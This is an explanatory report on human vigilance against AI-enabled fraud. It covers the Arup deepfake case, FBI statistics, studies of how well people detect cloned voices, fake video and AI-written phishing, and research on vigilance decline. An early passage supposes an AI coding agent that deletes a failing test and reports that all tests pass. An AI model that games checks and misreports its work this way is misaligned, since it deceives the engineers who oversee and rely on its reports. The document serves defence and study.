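# Human vigilance as the last safeguard against AI-enabled deception

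## What it means to make a person the last safeguard

AI-enabled deception is deception by people who use artificial intelligence (AI), for example to clone a voice, or by an AI system that misreports what it has done. Organisations usually have several controls against it, such as email filters and software that scores payments for risk. When a deception gets past all of them, many organisations depend on a person to catch it. That person is the last safeguard, the final control before harm. Examples are a finance clerk who decides whether to release a requested payment and an engineer who decides whether to accept an AI system's account of its own work.

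Banks can sometimes freeze stolen money after a transfer, but a designer should still treat the payments clerk as the last safeguard, because recovery depends on speed and partly on luck. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion across 3,900 incidents in 2025 and succeeded for $679 million, or 58 per cent. In one case, a bank recalled a wire of more than $6 million sent by a city government in Oregon because the FBI had dealt with the same receiving account a month earlier.

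### Two kinds of deception

In the more familiar kind of deception, a criminal uses AI to impersonate someone the victim trusts, usually with a deepfake, which is AI-made audio, image or video that imitates a real person. According to U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud*, a guide for business customers, an advanced attacker can build a convincing voice from 3 to 10 seconds of good audio, though the bank cites no test for that figure. Most senior executives can be heard for far longer than that in speeches, podcasts and company videos.

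In the other kind of deception, the message comes from the expected sender through the proper channel, but its content is false. Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to repair a fault and run the tests. The agent deletes a test that keeps failing and reports that all tests pass. Whether the agent in any sense meant to mislead makes no difference to the engineer who has to decide whether to accept the work. Confirming the sender's identity, the main defence against impersonation, gives no protection here, so the engineer has to check the work itself, for instance by running the original tests.

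### Noticing and verifying

Noticing means judging that something is wrong, while verifying means following a procedure that can work without suspicion. A clerk who thinks the finance director sounds odd on the phone has noticed something. Ringing the director's number on file before every change of bank details is verification, and it works just as well when the voice on the first call was perfect.

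Three controls come up constantly in advice on AI-enabled fraud.

- In a callback, the person who receives a request confirms it by contacting the supposed sender through details already on file. They never use a number or link that came with the request.
- Dual authorisation is a rule that two people must approve an action before it takes effect. U.S. Bank recommends it so that no single employee can request, approve and execute a transfer alone.
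- Employee alertness is the readiness of staff to spot warning signs, such as unusual urgency or a demand for secrecy, and to stop when they see them. Organisations try to raise it through awareness sessions and simulated attacks.

Alertness means only noticing that something may be wrong. A callback is a verifying control only if a rule triggers it. If the policy tells staff to call back "when in doubt", they will call only if they notice something suspicious, and a good enough fake will give them no reason to. Dual authorisation can also depend on alertness if the second person merely looks the request over, as a later section discusses.

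In TechTarget's *Deepfake era demands proof-based security, not just awareness*, Diana Rothfuss of the software company SAS argues that training people to recognise suspicious messages "breaks down" when an employee believes that an executive is on the line with an urgent request. Rothfuss recommends "separating authority from authentication", so that even when an executive has the right to order a payment, the clerk still needs proof that the order came from that executive. SAS has an interest in the matter because it sells anti-fraud software, but the argument does not depend on its products.

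### Hits, misses and false alarms

To describe how people notice things, psychologists use signal detection theory, a set of measures that they and radar engineers developed in the 1950s. A hypothetical clerk handles 10,010 payment requests in a year, 10 of them fake.

| | Clerk flags it | Clerk passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake request (10) | Hit: 8 | Miss: 2 |
| Genuine request (10,000) | False alarm: 500 | Correct pass: 9,500 |

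The clerk's hit rate is 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Neither number means much alone, since a clerk who flagged every request would score a hit rate of 100 per cent. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", combines the two. It measures how well a person separates fake from genuine, whatever their readiness to flag:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. This clerk's d' is 0.842 − (−1.645), or about 2.49. A d' of zero would mean that the clerk was only guessing, flagging genuine requests as often as fakes.

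The criterion is how much evidence a person needs before flagging something, and it can change while sensitivity stays the same. Suppose that managers complain about delays and the clerk becomes more reluctant to flag, so that false alarms fall from 500 to 100. The clerk is still as good at telling fakes from genuine items, with d' at 2.49, but the hit rate drops to about 56 per cent and the clerk misses four or five fakes in the year instead of two.

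The base rate is the share of all items that are deceptive, here about one in a thousand. Because it is so low, the original clerk, though rather good, is nearly always wrong when suspicious: of 508 flagged requests, only 8 are fake, or one in 64. In *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, a discussion of fraud controls at banks, Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) assume that reviewing an alert by hand takes 15 minutes at a hypothetical regional bank. At that pace, the clerk's flags would take 127 hours a year to clear, with only two of those hours spent on actual fraud. An organisation might come to discourage flagging because of the time it takes, without ever deciding to.

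A mandatory callback has its own drawbacks, but it avoids this trade-off because the clerk does not have to decide whether a request looks suspicious enough to check.

### The Arup case

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. Kong reported in *Everyone looked real*, for the South China Morning Post, that the message concerned a secret transaction. The public did not learn the company's name until May.

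The employee suspected phishing (a fraudulent message that poses as a legitimate one) because the email called for secrecy, according to the police account in Magramo's CNN report, *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*. He was right, so the last safeguard had worked at that point.

The message also invited him to a group video conference. He joined, and the other participants appeared to be the chief financial officer and, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, four to six other staff. They looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised, and he put his doubts aside. Everyone on the call except him was fake. Police said the fraudsters had taken video and audio of the real people from YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate them (HKFP, 2024).

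In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the Secretary for Security explained that the fraudsters had recorded the conference in advance and did not interact with the employee during it. This was a large weakness in the forgery, but a junior employee may see nothing strange in a meeting where a superior gives orders and leaves. The supposed chief financial officer gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts.

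*A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reported that the fraud came to light when he checked with the head office in the United Kingdom. Police received a report on 29 January. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images and said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* reported that the firm declined to confirm the sum, so the HK$200 million is the police figure. Jagtiani and colleagues give the loss as nearly HK$25 million, but they seem to have confused Hong Kong and US dollars.

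The employee detected the deception, but then tried to settle his doubt with evidence the attacker had supplied. People often cite the case as proof that deepfakes are too good to detect, but this sequence of events suggests a more specific problem. The video call felt like an independent check on the email, when it was part of the same fraud. Contact with the real head office finally exposed the scheme. That check required no skill in spotting fakes, and he could have made it before the first transfer.

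Hong Kong police now advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test the caller through conversation. Either step would probably have exposed a recording. But an employee has to be suspicious enough to test the chief financial officer in front of colleagues, and criminals have moved beyond recordings. Jagtiani and colleagues cite an IBM analysis of AI-generated voices and video in live calls. The police also advise verifying by phone when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or audio recording. A company can do the same for payment requests from executives by calling a number on file, a check that does not depend on how convincing the fake is.

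### How much of this fraud there is

The best official count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it tagged as AI-related. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion reported to IC3 that year. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, and most of that money would not have gone through a company's payments department.

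The category closest to the Arup case is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Its reported losses for the year came to $3.05 billion. Only 135 complaints were tagged as AI-related, and they accounted for $30 million, or 1 per cent, of those losses. The Arup loss alone was almost as large as that $30 million.

IC3 applies the AI tag to any complaint that refers to AI, so the tag covers chatbot-written emails and could cover a bogus investment in "AI trading". U.S. Bank is therefore wrong to describe all 22,000 complaints as scams involving AI-generated voice or video. The count probably misses more AI-enabled scams than it wrongly includes, because a victim who never learns that a voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI. The FBI writes that many victims do not realise the extent to which AI may be involved. Some do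 not even know that they are being defrauded, as was true of 78 per cent of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI contacted in 2025. The figures also do not show a trend, since IC3 did not record the AI tag in its 2023 or 2024 data.

Other figures give a rough sense of what the FBI's count may leave out. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate is about seven times the FBI's figure and is extrapolated from the same complaints. In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged $129 million fraud that used AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers at companies worldwide, according to IBTimes UK's *Fake CEOs and Lawyers Tricked Companies Worldwide Into Sending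 $129M* (2026). If the charge is accurate, that scheme alone took more than four times as much as all the AI-tagged business email compromise in the FBI's 2025 data.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia published the article by Jagtiani and colleagues, but its numbers are not official statistics, and it carries a notice that the views are the authors' own. Its headline figure, that 79 per cent of financial institutions experienced attempted or actual fraud in 2024, comes from an industry survey of all payments fraud, whether or not it involved AI.

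The article is more useful on speed. It describes some executive impersonation frauds in which the money moves within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact, and concludes that firms should slow risky payments to give people time to judge. Delay may well help in such cases. At Arup, though, the transfers went on for about a week, and the time didn't help until somebody contacted the head office.

### Four questions to ask of any design

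1. Could the person notice? There has to be some difference between a fake and a genuine item that a person can perceive with the information and time they have. At Arup the email offered one, the demand for secrecy, while the faces and voices apparently offered none.

2. Will they still be looking? Someone who can spot a fake in a short test may have stopped checking closely after a thousand genuine requests, or after months of accurate reports from an AI system.

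3. Does the procedure work without suspicion? A simple way to find out is to assume that the employee believes the request completely and then ask what would still stop the payment. In the published accounts of the Arup case, nothing did.

4. Would the next check fail for the same reason? Two approvers who watched the same fake video call amount to one check. Jagtiani and colleagues raise the same concern about software, where several fraud detectors trained on the same past data will tend to miss the same new kind of attack. It applies equally to AI systems that misreport their work: if an engineer approves a change after reading the agent's summary, and a manager approves it after reading the engineer's note, nobody has looked at the tests.

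## Testing whether people can tell the fake from the real

Researchers usually test whether people can notice a fake by giving them a mixture of real and fake items and asking which is which. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and put overall accuracy at 55.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was 62 per cent for audio, 57 for video, 53 for images and 52 for text.

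An earlier version of the paper was titled *As good as chance*, and people sometimes quote it as proof that humans can only guess. The published version claims only that accuracy was not significantly above chance. For audio, the 95 per cent confidence interval, based on eight results, runs from 38 to 83 per cent. An interval that wide mostly means the studies disagree, probably because their fakes varied so much in quality. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found nearly the same accuracy, 56.1 per cent, but concluded that people do beat chance. The dispute hardly matters for designing a payment control, since 56 per cent is far too low either way. It matters more how well people detect the fakes that criminals can buy today.

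### Cloned voices

Older experiments gave higher figures. A 2021 study of 472 people put accuracy at 72.8 per cent, and *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites another in which 529 English and Mandarin speakers scored 73 per cent. These figures are out of date because, as Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) point out in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the fakes in the earlier studies did not come from state-of-the-art commercial tools.

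Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, which sells instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. They played 300 listeners clips one at a time, half of them cloned, and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices. About one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

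To see what such results mean in terms of sensitivity, take a listener who flags 60 per cent of fakes and 40 per cent of genuine voices:

d' = z(0.60) − z(0.40) = 0.253 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.51

The hypothetical clerk in the previous section had a d' of 2.49. A listener with a d' of 0.51 who heard one genuine and one fake clip side by side would pick out the fake about 64 per cent of the time. Telling this listener to be more suspicious would not help much, because to catch 95 per cent of fakes they would also have to flag about 87 per cent of genuine calls.

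People do worse when they have to judge whose voice they are hearing, as a clerk usually does when a caller claims to be the finance director. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to another 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. Listeners took a clone and its original for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same" to everything.

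Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. In one experiment, 50 British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones, and called 62 per cent of the real voices and 58 per cent of the clones human. The average d' (sensitivity) was 0.10, and it was 0.13 in another experiment with 50 new listeners. The researchers made each clone from about four minutes of speech. They removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every clip, real or fake, which took away some of the cues that listeners say they use. A criminal can edit a voicemail in the same way, but has less chance to do so in a live conversation.

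In the same study, Lavan and colleagues found that listeners called 81 per cent of the real voices human when these were mixed with generic AI voices that copied nobody. The figure fell to 62 per cent when the same recordings were mixed with voice clones. People seem to doubt genuine voices more when the fakes around them are good, so a false alarm rate measured with one set of fakes may not apply to another.

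Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, may have found this effect on a larger scale. They collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game, with fakes from 138 voice systems. They then compared the results with those of the 2021 study, which used the same game. Players caught 71.2 per cent of fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 per cent in 2021. But they judged only 64.1 per cent of genuine clips correctly, down from 72.7 per cent.

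Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical and are no worse at hearing fakes. Their figures do not quite support this. If listeners had only become readier to call a clip fake, they would have caught more fakes as well as raising more false alarms. But false alarms rose while the hit rate stayed flat, so d', which measures how well listeners tell fake from real, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. Some of the fall may come from the choice of clips, since some of the genuine recordings differed from those used in 2021.

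Commercial systems produced the hardest fakes in the game, and players caught 61.3 per cent of them, very close to Barrington and colleagues' figure. Müller works partly for Resemble AI, which sells voice synthesis, but that seems unlikely to bias the result in this direction.

The lowest score comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 people judged 16 clips of scam calls, half read by people and half by AI. Accuracy was 37.5 per cent, well below chance, and participants were often fairly confident when wrong. The scripts included "ums" and pauses, so the AI voices hesitated just as the humans did. The study shows how a cue such as hesitation can stop working once attackers copy it, but with 22 listeners, two human speakers and two AI voices, it is too small to show that people in general do worse than guessing.

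### Fake video

Participants in recent video experiments did better. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants judged deepfakes correctly 282 times out of 390 and real videos correctly 308 times out of 390. They were equally confident about both kinds of video, although they were less accurate on the fakes. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the person on screen was the one named, and were right about 73 per cent of the fakes and 81 per cent of all videos.

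| Study | Task | Fakes caught | Genuine items judged correctly | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones, 50 listeners | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones, 300 listeners | 61% | 67% | 0.73 |
| Müller and Choong | AI voices of many kinds, 1,768 listeners | 71% | 64% | 0.92 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Video, 780 judgements | 72% | 79% | 1.40 |

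Lavan and colleagues measured d' for each listener and took the average. The other values in the table are calculated from the overall percentages, so they are approximate.

People's better scores on video do not justify trusting a video call. A fake video can contain more kinds of errors, such as lip movements that do not match the sound, but experimenters often use existing collections of fakes, which may lag behind current tools. At the sensitivity in the table's last row, people still accepted more than a quarter of the fakes as real, even though they were looking for them.

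### From a short clip to a live call

Barrington and colleagues' clips lasted about five seconds on average. The listeners did not know the speakers, had nothing to lose and knew that some of the voices were fake. A clerk on a call with an apparent finance director is in a very different position, and some of the differences raise accuracy while others lower it.

The lack of a warning probably lowers accuracy most. Experiment participants concentrate on whether a voice is real, while a clerk taking a call is thinking about the payment. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool outside the laboratory for this reason. Fakes are also far rarer at work than in a test, which tends to make people miss a larger share of them, as the next section explains.

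A live call gives the listener more evidence. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones, though the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. For listeners who already have doubts, the researchers sensibly suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. Phone lines and conferencing software make judging a voice harder, however, because compression can hide small flaws in a fake and add flaws to a genuine voice.

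Knowing the speaker could make a cloned voice easier or harder to detect. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) cloned the voices of people who knew each other. Listeners who knew a voice rated its clone as no more trustworthy than the real recording, and sometimes less, while strangers tended to rate the clone higher. People who know a voice may therefore notice a difference, but the researchers asked for impressions and did not test whether anyone could spot the clone. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, including a direct test in which listeners correctly recognised a clone of their own professor's voice only 37 per cent of the time. Staff who say they would know the boss's voice anywhere may well recognise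 the real voice and still accept a good clone.

Time pressure and a plausible story should both make detection harder, but researchers have hardly tested either with cloned voices. In the closest test, by Gohsen and colleagues, 30 people tried to detect cloned newsreader voices while also watching for a pair of digits on a screen. Accuracy was 66 per cent with the second task and 68 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the same people heard the voices over news footage that did not show the speaker, they scored 75 per cent, perhaps because they had practised by then. Watching for digits is much easier than dealing with an impatient executive, so the result is weak evidence about pressure at work.

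The laboratory figures are more likely to overstate a clerk's ability to spot a fake than to understate it. The main exception is a clerk who is already suspicious and can question the caller.

### AI-written messages

A written message has no voice or face to examine, and good spelling is no longer much evidence of who wrote it. Experiments with written messages mostly measure whether people click a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its target, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of phishing email.

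| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, every figure above 50 per cent could easily be off by 20 points. The participants had also agreed to receive emails from the study, which probably made them readier to click, although the control group had agreed to this too. The result is good evidence that tailored emails work better than ordinary ones, but weak evidence that AI equals human experts, particularly because the experts sent one email to their whole group while the AI wrote to each person individually. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the study, reports the same 101 people, so it should not count as a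 replication.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing awareness training. Given only an email address, their system searched the web for the person and wrote a message for about three cents. Recipients clicked on 3.9 per cent of generic emails, 10.0 per cent of those personalised by AI and 24.2 per cent of those personalised by people. AI personalisation again worked, but the click rate was far below 54 per cent and human writers did much better. The researchers used only models they could run on their own machines, so an attacker with a stronger model might close some of the gap.

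In another university test of roughly 9,000 employees, AI-written emails posing as internal messages worked at least as well as other templates (*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, 2024).

None of these figures is a detection rate, because a person who does not click may have spotted the fake or may never have read the email. The researchers also did not count how many genuine emails people rejected, so nobody can calculate d' from the results.

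### Judging the request instead of the voice

The best argument for relying on human judgement is that an attacker who copies a voice perfectly still has to ask for something. The request often involves a new bank account, unusual secrecy or a skipped step, and someone who knows the business can find that odd even if the voice sounds right. The Arup employee was suspicious of the first email for this reason.

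An experiment with live phone calls provides some support. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested vishing, or phishing by phone, on 240 people who played a company secretary and took calls from an AI system without knowing that it was one. The system posed, for example, as IT support and asked for a password. When the researchers told participants only to behave professionally, 46 of 60 gave away the information it requested. The number fell to 20 of 60 among those who were told that the company had suffered such attacks and that secretaries must protect its information. This group had learned which requests to distrust but had no training in how synthetic speech sounds.

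Across the whole experiment, 116 people did not give up the information, and 48 of them stalled, for instance by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email. Longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed. That may mean time helps people think, or only that people who resist make the call longer.

But attackers can choose a story that fits the target. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had AI write phishing emails to 180 working adults in the United States, using four levels of detail about each person's job. The odds that a person said they would click rose by 28 per cent with each added level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details lowered the odds, as did requests that came through the wrong channel. Participants knew that every message was fake, so the study shows what makes a fake more convincing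 but not how well people would spot one in an inbox.

Attackers make such mistakes too rarely for a company to depend on them. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the AI gathered accurate and useful information on 88 per cent of its targets. Some genuine requests also look odd, because companies do make confidential acquisitions and suppliers do change banks. TechTarget writes that users can no longer rely on "instinct or context cues". The phone experiment suggests that this is too strong, since clear warnings about what to protect cut disclosures by more than half. Yet a third of the people given the strongest warnings still gave the secret away, which is a poor result for a last safeguard.

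### How many flags would be right

Suppose a company handles 20,000 payment requests a year, of which 4 are fraudulent. Its staff flag 60 per cent of the fakes and 10 per cent of the genuine requests. These illustrative rates imply a d' of about 1.5, better than any result in the table of voice and video studies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Genuine | 1,999.6 | 17,996.4 | 19,996 |

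Staff would raise about 2,002 flags a year, and only 2.4 of them, or about one in 830, would be right. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each, as in the earlier example, would take about 500 hours. Staff would still miss one or two frauds a year.

At the hit and false-alarm rates Barrington and colleagues measured for cloned voices, the staff would catch about as many frauds but raise roughly 6,500 false alarms.

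### Running an in-house test

A company can test in an afternoon how well its staff can tell the fake from the real. The method below is for cloned voices, but it works for video and written messages with small changes.

1. Get written consent from a few executives whose voices the staff know, and clone them with a current commercial tool. Old or free samples will make the staff look better than they are.

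2. Record the same executives saying similar things. Gohsen and colleagues had their clones speak the exact words of the genuine clips, so that the wording could not give a fake away, and never played a listener both versions in the same task. Send all the clips through the phone or conferencing system that the company actually uses.

3. Mix equal numbers of fake and genuine clips in random order, and do not tell people the proportion. For video, include fakes of the sound alone, the picture alone and both, as in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026).

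4. Ask each person to mark every clip as genuine or fake and to say how sure they are. Keep the answers back until the end. Müller and Choong's players saw the answer after every clip, and accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds but 71 per cent among those who had played more than 15.

5. Count hits and false alarms, then calculate d'. If someone flags all of the fakes or none of the genuine clips, the formula breaks down. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before working out the rates.

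Thirty employees who each judge 20 fakes and 20 genuine clips produce 600 judgements of each kind. If they flag 360 of the fakes and 240 of the genuine clips, their hit rate is 60 per cent, their false-alarm rate is 40 per cent, and d' is about 0.5. That is enough data to judge the group but not to rank individuals, because an employee who catches 12 of 20 fakes could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

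A second round can measure what context adds. Testers put each clip inside a payment request, making half the requests routine and half unusual, with genuine and fake voices in both halves. If staff flag unusual requests whether the voice is genuine or fake, they are judging the request rather than the voice. The number of false alarms on genuine but unusual requests shows how much extra work this approach would cause.

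Everyone in the test knows that fakes are coming, so the score is closer to an upper limit on how well they would do without warning than to a prediction of it. A low score is reason enough not to rely on staff recognising a voice. Even if staff score well, the test shows only that they can hear the difference when they are listening for it.

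## Estimating how attention fails when deception is rare

Most of the experiments described so far used short tests in which about half the items were fake. At work, a person may have to watch for hours and may meet a fake once a year or never. Psychologists have found that people detect less as a monitoring task goes on (the vigilance decrement) and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). A designer needs to know which effect applies to a given job, because they call for different remedies.

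### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in regular jumps for two hours and had to report occasional double jumps. Detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams.

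Later experiments showed the same pattern. The chapter reports that at least half of the final loss comes within 15 minutes, and that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes. The size of the decline varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85 to 75 per cent in one, and from around 70 to just above 50 per cent in the other two.

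Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline. A telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to pay special attention, as a manager might after staff miss a fraud, had no effect.

### Which tasks show the largest decline

See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions, to find out when sensitivity (d') falls during a watch. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. *The vigilance decrement* reports an average decline of 0.73 on a standardised scale where zero means no change.

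The size of the decline depended on how fast the items arrived and what kind of comparison people made. It was largest when people judged a physical quality, such as loudness, against a standard they had to remember. In those tasks, the predicted decline rose from near zero at five items a minute to about 1.0 at sixty. When people compared symbols, such as digits, with everything they needed in view, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In the other combinations, speed made little difference.

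Listening for something slightly wrong in a colleague's voice means comparing a sound with a memory, so screening a rapid stream of calls this way would be the kind of task most vulnerable to declining attention. Comparing the account number on an invoice with the number on file is much less vulnerable, because both numbers are in view and a clerk who does this ten times an hour is working far below the speeds at which the decline appeared.

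### Competing explanations

According to resource theory, keeping watch uses up limited mental resources faster than the brain can restore them. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, cite studies in which blood flow in the brain slowed as a task went on, and slowed more when the task relied on memory. This fits the theory, but blood flow might also slow because people have stopped trying.

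An older explanation, underload, is that the task offers too little to do, so people become less alert and their minds wander. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite as evidence against it that people who have just finished a vigilance task rate it as mentally demanding. Those ratings do not rule out underload, because repeatedly bringing a wandering mind back to a dull display can be hard work. In a newer version, the resource-control account, mental capacity stays the same but people gradually lose control over where they direct it.

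Kurzban and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2013, based on opportunity cost. On their account, the feeling of effort reflects the value of other things the mind could be doing. An hour of watching without detecting anything makes those alternatives more attractive. If this were the whole explanation, higher stakes should largely solve the problem. Motivation does help, but Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) describe its effect as modest in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*.

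The best way to separate these explanations is to look at the errors people make. If people are running out of a mental resource, they should get worse at telling targets from other items even while paying attention. If their minds are wandering, they should sometimes miss obvious targets.

### Lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion

Detection can also fall because people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting deception. When false alarms are very rare, this change is hard to distinguish from a loss of sensitivity.

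Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent, with no false alarms among 100 genuine items in either period. The correction described in the previous section gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent both times, so d' appears to fall from 3.42 to 2.83. But a watcher whose true d' stayed at 3.5, and who only became more cautious, would usually produce the same counts, because the expected number of false alarms would be 0.4 in the first period and 0.06 in the second.

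Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many reported losses of sensitivity are errors of this kind. They showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they included the names of other animals as lures, because people would accept some of these by mistake. When they counted every word, sensitivity seemed to fall. When they compared only targets and lures, they found that the criterion had become stricter and sensitivity had not changed.

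Fraulini and colleagues replied that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of the criterion too, so those measures cannot rule out a loss of sensitivity. That is true, but the same distortion weakens the older evidence that sensitivity falls. Two of these critics, Gabriella Hancock and James Szalma, later helped repeat the word task with 130 people. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) reports that Thomson and colleagues' results held up with corrected measures.

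McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used a better method, varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it. This gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion for reporting a signal moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because a person who isn't paying attention misses strong signals as well as weak ones. Among 99 young adults, the researchers found all three changes between the start and end of the task.

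Later work has mostly confirmed the stricter criterion and the lapses, but not the loss of sensitivity. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to existing data from 553 people and found that those two changes explained the decline. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. The largest new experiment, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even though its 356 participants judged noisy images at 40 a minute, conditions meant to provoke one.

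Some experiments still report a fall in sensitivity (d'). In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, d' fell from 3.88 to 3.22 over 40 minutes. But the published averages imply false-alarm rates of only about 2 per cent, where estimates of d' are least reliable. Sensitivity may fall in some fast and demanding tasks, but growing caution and lapses are probably the usual causes of declining detection. This counts against resource theory as a general explanation, but it does not show whether people lapse because they are underloaded or because they would rather think about something else.

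The cause matters when choosing a remedy.

- If sensitivity has fallen, staff need rest or an easier comparison. Pressing them to flag more will mostly add false alarms.
- If the criterion has become stricter, the person may have learned, correctly, that fakes hardly ever come. Rest does not change that belief, but more frequent targets or a greater reward for flagging might.
- If attention is lapsing, interruptions can help. So can a procedure that makes the person act on every item, such as typing in the account number from the supplier's file before a payment can go ahead.

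### How rarity increases misses

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that rarity alone can make people miss targets, even when they have unlimited time to look. Their participants searched cluttered images for a target and missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening service over nine months. This raised the proportion of cancers from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Six of them later read all 100 in one session, knowing it was a study.

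| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Study session, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the study session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The published rates imply a stricter criterion and a lower d' in the clinic (1.37, against 1.79 in the study session). The comparison is imperfect because a false alarm in the study session had no consequences for a patient. But Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real.

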